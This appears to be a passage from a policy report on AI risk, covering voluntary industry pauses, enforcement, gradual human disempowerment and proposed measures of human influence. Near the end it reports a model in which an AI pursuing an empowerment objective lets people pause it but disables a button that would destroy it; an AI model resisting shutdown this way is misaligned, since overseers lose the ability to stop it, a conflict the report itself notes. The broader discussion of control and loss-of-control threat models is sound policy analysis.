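The most common objection to slowing down is that somebody else won't. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Safeguards also use computing power that could go to experiments. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes the monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August. A rival with the same computing power that skipped this monitoring could run about six experiments for every five of OpenAI's.

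That August, while OpenAI was pausing some of its training, Anthropic saw no need to pause. A month later, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman had by then raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with his staff, though agreement with competitors was expected to be difficult. Companies have their worst incidents at different times, so each may be willing to pause when the others are not. An agreement made in advance would partly solve this problem.

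Competition between countries is a harder problem. Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks safety agreements with China. These aims conflict, because China has less reason to accept limits if it sees the controls as an attempt to keep it behind. But if American companies were a year ahead, they could slow down for a few months to work on safety without losing their lead.

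Critics may also suspect that the leaders want rules for their own benefit. Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that Amodei's earlier proposals would draw accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance. This suspicion is reasonable whenever a company helps write its own rules, but it is weaker for a limit on the most capable models, which would bind the leaders first and let others catch up. Altman and Brockman argued for this focus in an earlier proposal with Ilya Sutskever, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. They warned against applying similar standards to far less capable technology.

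A slowdown would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years. If AI's benefits were worth the same each year for a century, and losing control would forfeit all of them, a one-year delay would lose about 1% of the total. The delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of losing control by more than about one percentage point. If the benefits lasted much longer, an even smaller reduction would justify it. This rough calculation doesn't account for the people who would die during the delay and get none of the later benefits.

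Enforcement is the least developed part of all these proposals. An agreement between competitors to hold back their products can break competition law, and Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination will need government support. Aguirre thinks governments could verify limits on computing through the few companies that make specialised AI chips. Outsiders can measure the perplexity of an open-weight model, as Ivanov did, but for a closed model they need access to the version from before reinforcement learning. They would also need test text that no developer had trained on. OpenAI's internal code can't serve as a common test, because rivals might train on it if OpenAI shared it with them.

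Embedded evaluators could solve much of the access problem. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and wants them to verify that companies keep their commitments, report incidents and help assess whether models and training methods are safe. That would make it much harder for a company to exceed a limit in secret. An agreement would also have to give somebody the power to stop a training run when a breach is reported.

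## Can people lose control even if every system is supervised?

People could lose control of an economy or a government even if somebody supervised every AI system in it. Supervision gives a person power over a system, but it doesn't determine how fast companies must move to stay in business, who earns the money, or whose wishes a government has to take seriously. It is much less clear how likely this loss of control is or whether people could reverse it.

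The best-known account, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), describes how humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI system seizing power or even disobeying its owner.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues think economies and governments serve people fairly well today, for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The second is that these institutions depend on people. In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. Companies need customers with wages to spend, governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey.

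The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has lived in a society that didn't need people. Countries that live off oil come closest. Their governments depend less on citizens' taxes and can use oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal, which makes it easier to ignore everyone else. This is decent evidence, but there are exceptions, such as Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. People's influence therefore comes partly from being needed and partly from laws and habits that may outlast the need.

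The next premise is that AI could remove the need for human work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. AI might eventually do nearly all cognitive work, including any new jobs. Much of the argument depends on this prediction, which has little historical support so far, since labour's share of American income has stayed near 60% for over a century.

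People can lose control without anyone intending it. A company that replaces an accountant with a cheaper and more accurate agent makes a sensible choice, and the agent may do exactly what the company wants. But if most employers do the same, people earn a smaller share of income, have less to spend, and lose the power to strike.

Governments could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on their work or taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because protecting people's place in the economy would depend entirely on the government continuing to care about them. Companies could also use their new wealth to lobby against the tax.

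In the milder outcome, called relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous but have little say in what the economy or the state does. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford basics such as land and energy because AI systems can put these to more profitable use. The milder outcome follows fairly directly from the premises, while the severe one also requires people to fail, for years, to use the votes and property they still have.

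### A company where every agent has an approver

Suppose the payroll company now uses agents for pricing, customer support and hiring as well as bug fixes. Every agent has a named approver who understands its work and can stop it within a minute. The company charges $10 a month for each person on a customer's payroll, and $1 of that pays for the approvers' time. A rival reviews almost none of its agents' work and charges $9. Its mistakes are rare enough that customers don't notice them for a year or two, so the first company's customers start to switch.

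The approvers can still stop any agent, but their manager can't keep paying for this much review without losing the business, so she gives each approver more agents and less time. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of pressure throughout the economy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much more optimistic overall, but they partly agree in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They write that requiring a person to approve every action usually either turns the person into a rubber stamp or means losing to a less safe competitor.

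A law that required both companies to do the same review would remove the rival's advantage. So competition makes it hard for one company to avoid losing control on its own, but the loss is not inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues favour such rules but expect them to be stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade a rule that costs them more, and countries also compete with each other.

Suppose better tools cut the cost of review to almost nothing, so the company keeps its approvers and has no oversight gap. Fifty accountants have still lost their jobs, and any of them might once have refused to apply the cheaper reading of the holiday-pay rule or told a newspaper about it. An approver could still object, but she is much easier to replace than fifty accountants. The company's customers are also replacing staff with agents, so they employ fewer people, and those who remain have less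 bargaining power. The company's oversight metrics would not measure any of these changes.

### Control at different levels

Chin and colleagues define control as setting goals and reliably achieving them, and they apply it to individuals, organised groups such as companies and governments, and humanity as a whole. By this definition, each approver at the payroll company controls her agents, but the company doesn't control its own pace, and the accountants have lost control of their working lives.

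No one is in charge of humanity, but it can sometimes act as though it were in control. For example, countries noticed that the ozone layer was thinning and agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer is gradually recovering. For this to work, enough governments have to be able to notice a problem, agree on a response and enforce it, but nobody has to control every factory.

Groups can lose control even when several people check their work. In May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, Starbucks in South Korea promoted a tumbler it called a "tank", with a slogan that an AI tool had reportedly produced. Many people thought the slogan mocked the country's democracy movement. Chin and colleagues report that seven people took part in a four-stage approval process. Some signed off without opening the attachments, and staff reportedly added the slogan later without sending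 it for approval. The company lost control of its advertising and its chief executive lost his job, although the AI tool gained no power.

Courts face a similar problem when people use AI to produce fake evidence, which is easy to make but hard to check. Judges become less able to establish the facts, even though a person directs each AI system involved. Supervision doesn't help because the person supervising the system is the one faking the evidence.

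Checking systems one at a time can also miss failures that they share. Suppose 100 companies each run an agent that fails on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, about one company has a failure on a typical day. If all 100 agents rely on the same provider and fail together, each company's failure rate is the same, but all the failures happen on the same day. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that by late 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models through APIs.

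### Whose control?

Suppose the payroll company's founder eventually runs it with 1,000 agents and no other staff. She catches every planted fault, can stop all the agents in seconds, and takes responsibility for everything they do. She would score very well on nearly all the measures of control described so far. Only the tracking condition of meaningful human control might reveal a problem, because the moral reasons it covers could include other people's interests.

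"Human control" is an incomplete goal unless it specifies which humans. Chin and colleagues point out that one party can gain control at another's expense. Voters restrain a government by threatening to remove it, and a government can restrain voters by limiting what they may say. If the government has much better AI than its citizens, the balance between them may shift even though people remain in charge of every system.

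Police and armies are the most worrying case. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and Kulveit and colleagues regard this as an important limit on what governments can do. Well-controlled machines would not refuse, so better control over each machine would give more power to whoever issues the orders. This is a serious drawback of a safeguard that otherwise seems good. It is a reason to spread authority over such machines among several people and institutions, rather than to make the machines harder to control.

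Bank regulation is a partial model for limiting concentration among AI companies. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators set stricter requirements for the banks whose failure would do the most damage. They keep the strictest category empty to deter any bank from growing into it. Chin and colleagues suggest that AI companies' obligations could similarly increase with their importance. Such obligations would make a collapse less dangerous, but they wouldn't by themselves give the public more say in what these companies do.

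### Could ordinary means be enough?

Narayanan and Kapoor think people and organisations can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change the world. They expect people to have time to adapt, and a growing share of human work to be specifying what AI systems should do and checking that they do it, much as many factory workers now monitor machines. If they are right, institutions will still need people, and the main premise of the argument for gradual disempowerment is false.

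They also expect companies to have a commercial incentive to control AI well, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had a strong reputation for safety and did well, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit had worse safety records and failed. Regulation can create this incentive where the market doesn't. Steamboat and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the costs.

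This is a strong reply to worries about accidents but a weaker one to worries about influence. Customers and regulators can see a crash and respond to it. If the payroll agent makes no mistakes, its customers are happy, and the market gives the company no reason to protect the accountants' say in how it behaves. Checking agents' work may not provide many jobs either. Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents, described earlier, involved only about 50 human reviews a week, though that count excludes the work of instructing agents.

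Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow change also looks less secure than when they made it. They cited a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of working hours. Software development has since changed much faster, as at the company that doubled its developers' output within ten months. Hospitals and courts may still take decades to change. But oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that AI's effects arriving gradually doesn't show that AI is like past technologies. Disempowerment could be gradual too, so a slow pace would give people time to respond but wouldn't guarantee that they do.

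The two sides are closer on the concentration of power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a company could become so powerful that its eventual bankruptcy would be little comfort, and they want policy to favour resilience and decentralisation. Their analysis excludes military AI, so it doesn't cover the case of soldiers who can refuse orders.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) raises a different objection, which is that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that makes it worse but leave out the feedback that would slow or reverse it. It argues that societies debate, organise and fight back, so a smooth loss of control with no real opposition is implausible. The paper seems right that the process would not be smooth, but this is less reassuring about the outcome, because people can lose a conflict, and AI surveillance could make protest harder.

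Companies sometimes reverse decisions to hand work to AI. The payments company Klarna replaced much of its customer service with an AI assistant, found that quality suffered because the assistant was worse than people at difficult cases, and started hiring people again. If the assistant had been better, Klarna would have had no commercial reason to bring them back.

### Can AI give individuals more control?

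AI can also let one person do more. Someone who can't program can now make software, and a small manufacturer can produce instructional videos it could never have afforded. One of the payroll company's former accountants might use agents to start a competing business. These are gains in control, because people can set and achieve goals that were previously out of reach.

How long the gains last depends partly on how people use AI. Chin and colleagues describe trials in which people practised fraction problems with an AI assistant and then lost access to it without warning. They solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. In a study of management consultants, those who gave AI selected tasks and kept using their own judgment improved their professional skills, while those who handed over most of the thinking gained no new skills.

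People can also become more capable while losing influence. If AI doubles what the accountant can do and multiplies what a large company can do by a hundred, she can achieve more than before but is less likely to win a dispute with the company. This matters little if she wants to build a website, but a great deal if she wants to change a law that the company wants to keep.

### Measuring influence

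Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators of human influence but don't calculate them. For the economy, they suggest AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and how much money AI spends unsupervised. For politics, they suggest AI's role in making policy and the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can understand it. Economists have long tracked labour's share of GDP, but it could stay at 60% while a few highly paid people earned most of that income. Counting the decisions that AI mainly makes is also difficult, since the trial with 50 analysts showed how easily people adopt an agent's choices as their own.

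They also do not settle how to tell helpful assistance from harmful displacement, or where the tipping points are. Even for military AI alone, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for more research to formally define gradual disempowerment, and only suggests methods that might detect it early.

Researchers have made more progress with individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that users might come to believe false things, adopt value judgments that weren't their own, or act against their values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among conversations that users submitted with feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though a change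 in who sent feedback could explain this. Users also rated such conversations above average, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to whether they are keeping control. The study measures the potential for harm in single conversations, so it would not include someone who lost her job to an agent.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines a formal index of disempowerment for a person who takes advice from an AI system. The index is what she could originally have achieved alone minus what she can expect to achieve with the advice. If she could have reached 10 on some scale and now expects 7, her disempowerment is 3. The index uses her original goals, and the paper does not cover cases in which the advice changes what she wants.

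A more ambitious measure covers whole populations. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure a person's power by how many different goals she could achieve, whatever she happens to want. With the settings they favour, her power in bits is

I = log₂ Σ C²

C is her chance of achieving a particular goal, reduced if the goal takes a long time to achieve, and the sum covers all her possible goals. Someone who can achieve any of 8 goals immediately and with certainty has 3 bits of power. If each attempt worked only half the time, she would have 1 bit.

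They combine everyone's power like this:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum covers all the people, and ξ sets how strongly the measure penalises inequality. If four people have 3 bits each and ξ is 1, then P is 1. If one of them becomes able to achieve a million goals, which is about 20 bits, while the other three fall to 1 bit each, average power rises from 3 bits to 5.7, but P falls to about −0.6. Giving the most powerful person even more power would hardly change P. P therefore reflects the concentration of power, which most measures of control miss.

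It still measures private options better than public influence. A wealthy person could achieve many of her goals under a government that ignored her. Heitzig and Potham mention the alternative of measuring groups' power to achieve shared goals, which would come closer to what voters or workers might lose.

They also propose making AI systems pursue a long-term version of this measure. This is riskier than using the measure to monitor society. In their model, such a system would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because losing the system permanently would reduce people's power. That conflicts with this report's definition of human control, which requires that people be able to stop a system even when it calculates that they would be better off keeping it.

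Heitzig and Potham have so far analysed only small invented situations, and they plan to develop methods for larger ones. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies a related measure to the computer game Crafter, but there the measure captures an artificial agent's power over the game rather than people's power.

A score for humanity would also hide how influence is distributed and which decisions people can still challenge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes human agency on a scale from 0 to 1 but leaves both questions open. A government could test part of this by following a random sample of people who contest an AI system's decision about their benefits, and recording how many reach an official with the authority to change it, how long that takes, and how often the decision changes. Comparing the results for rich and poor applicants would also show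 whether one group can challenge decisions more effectively.
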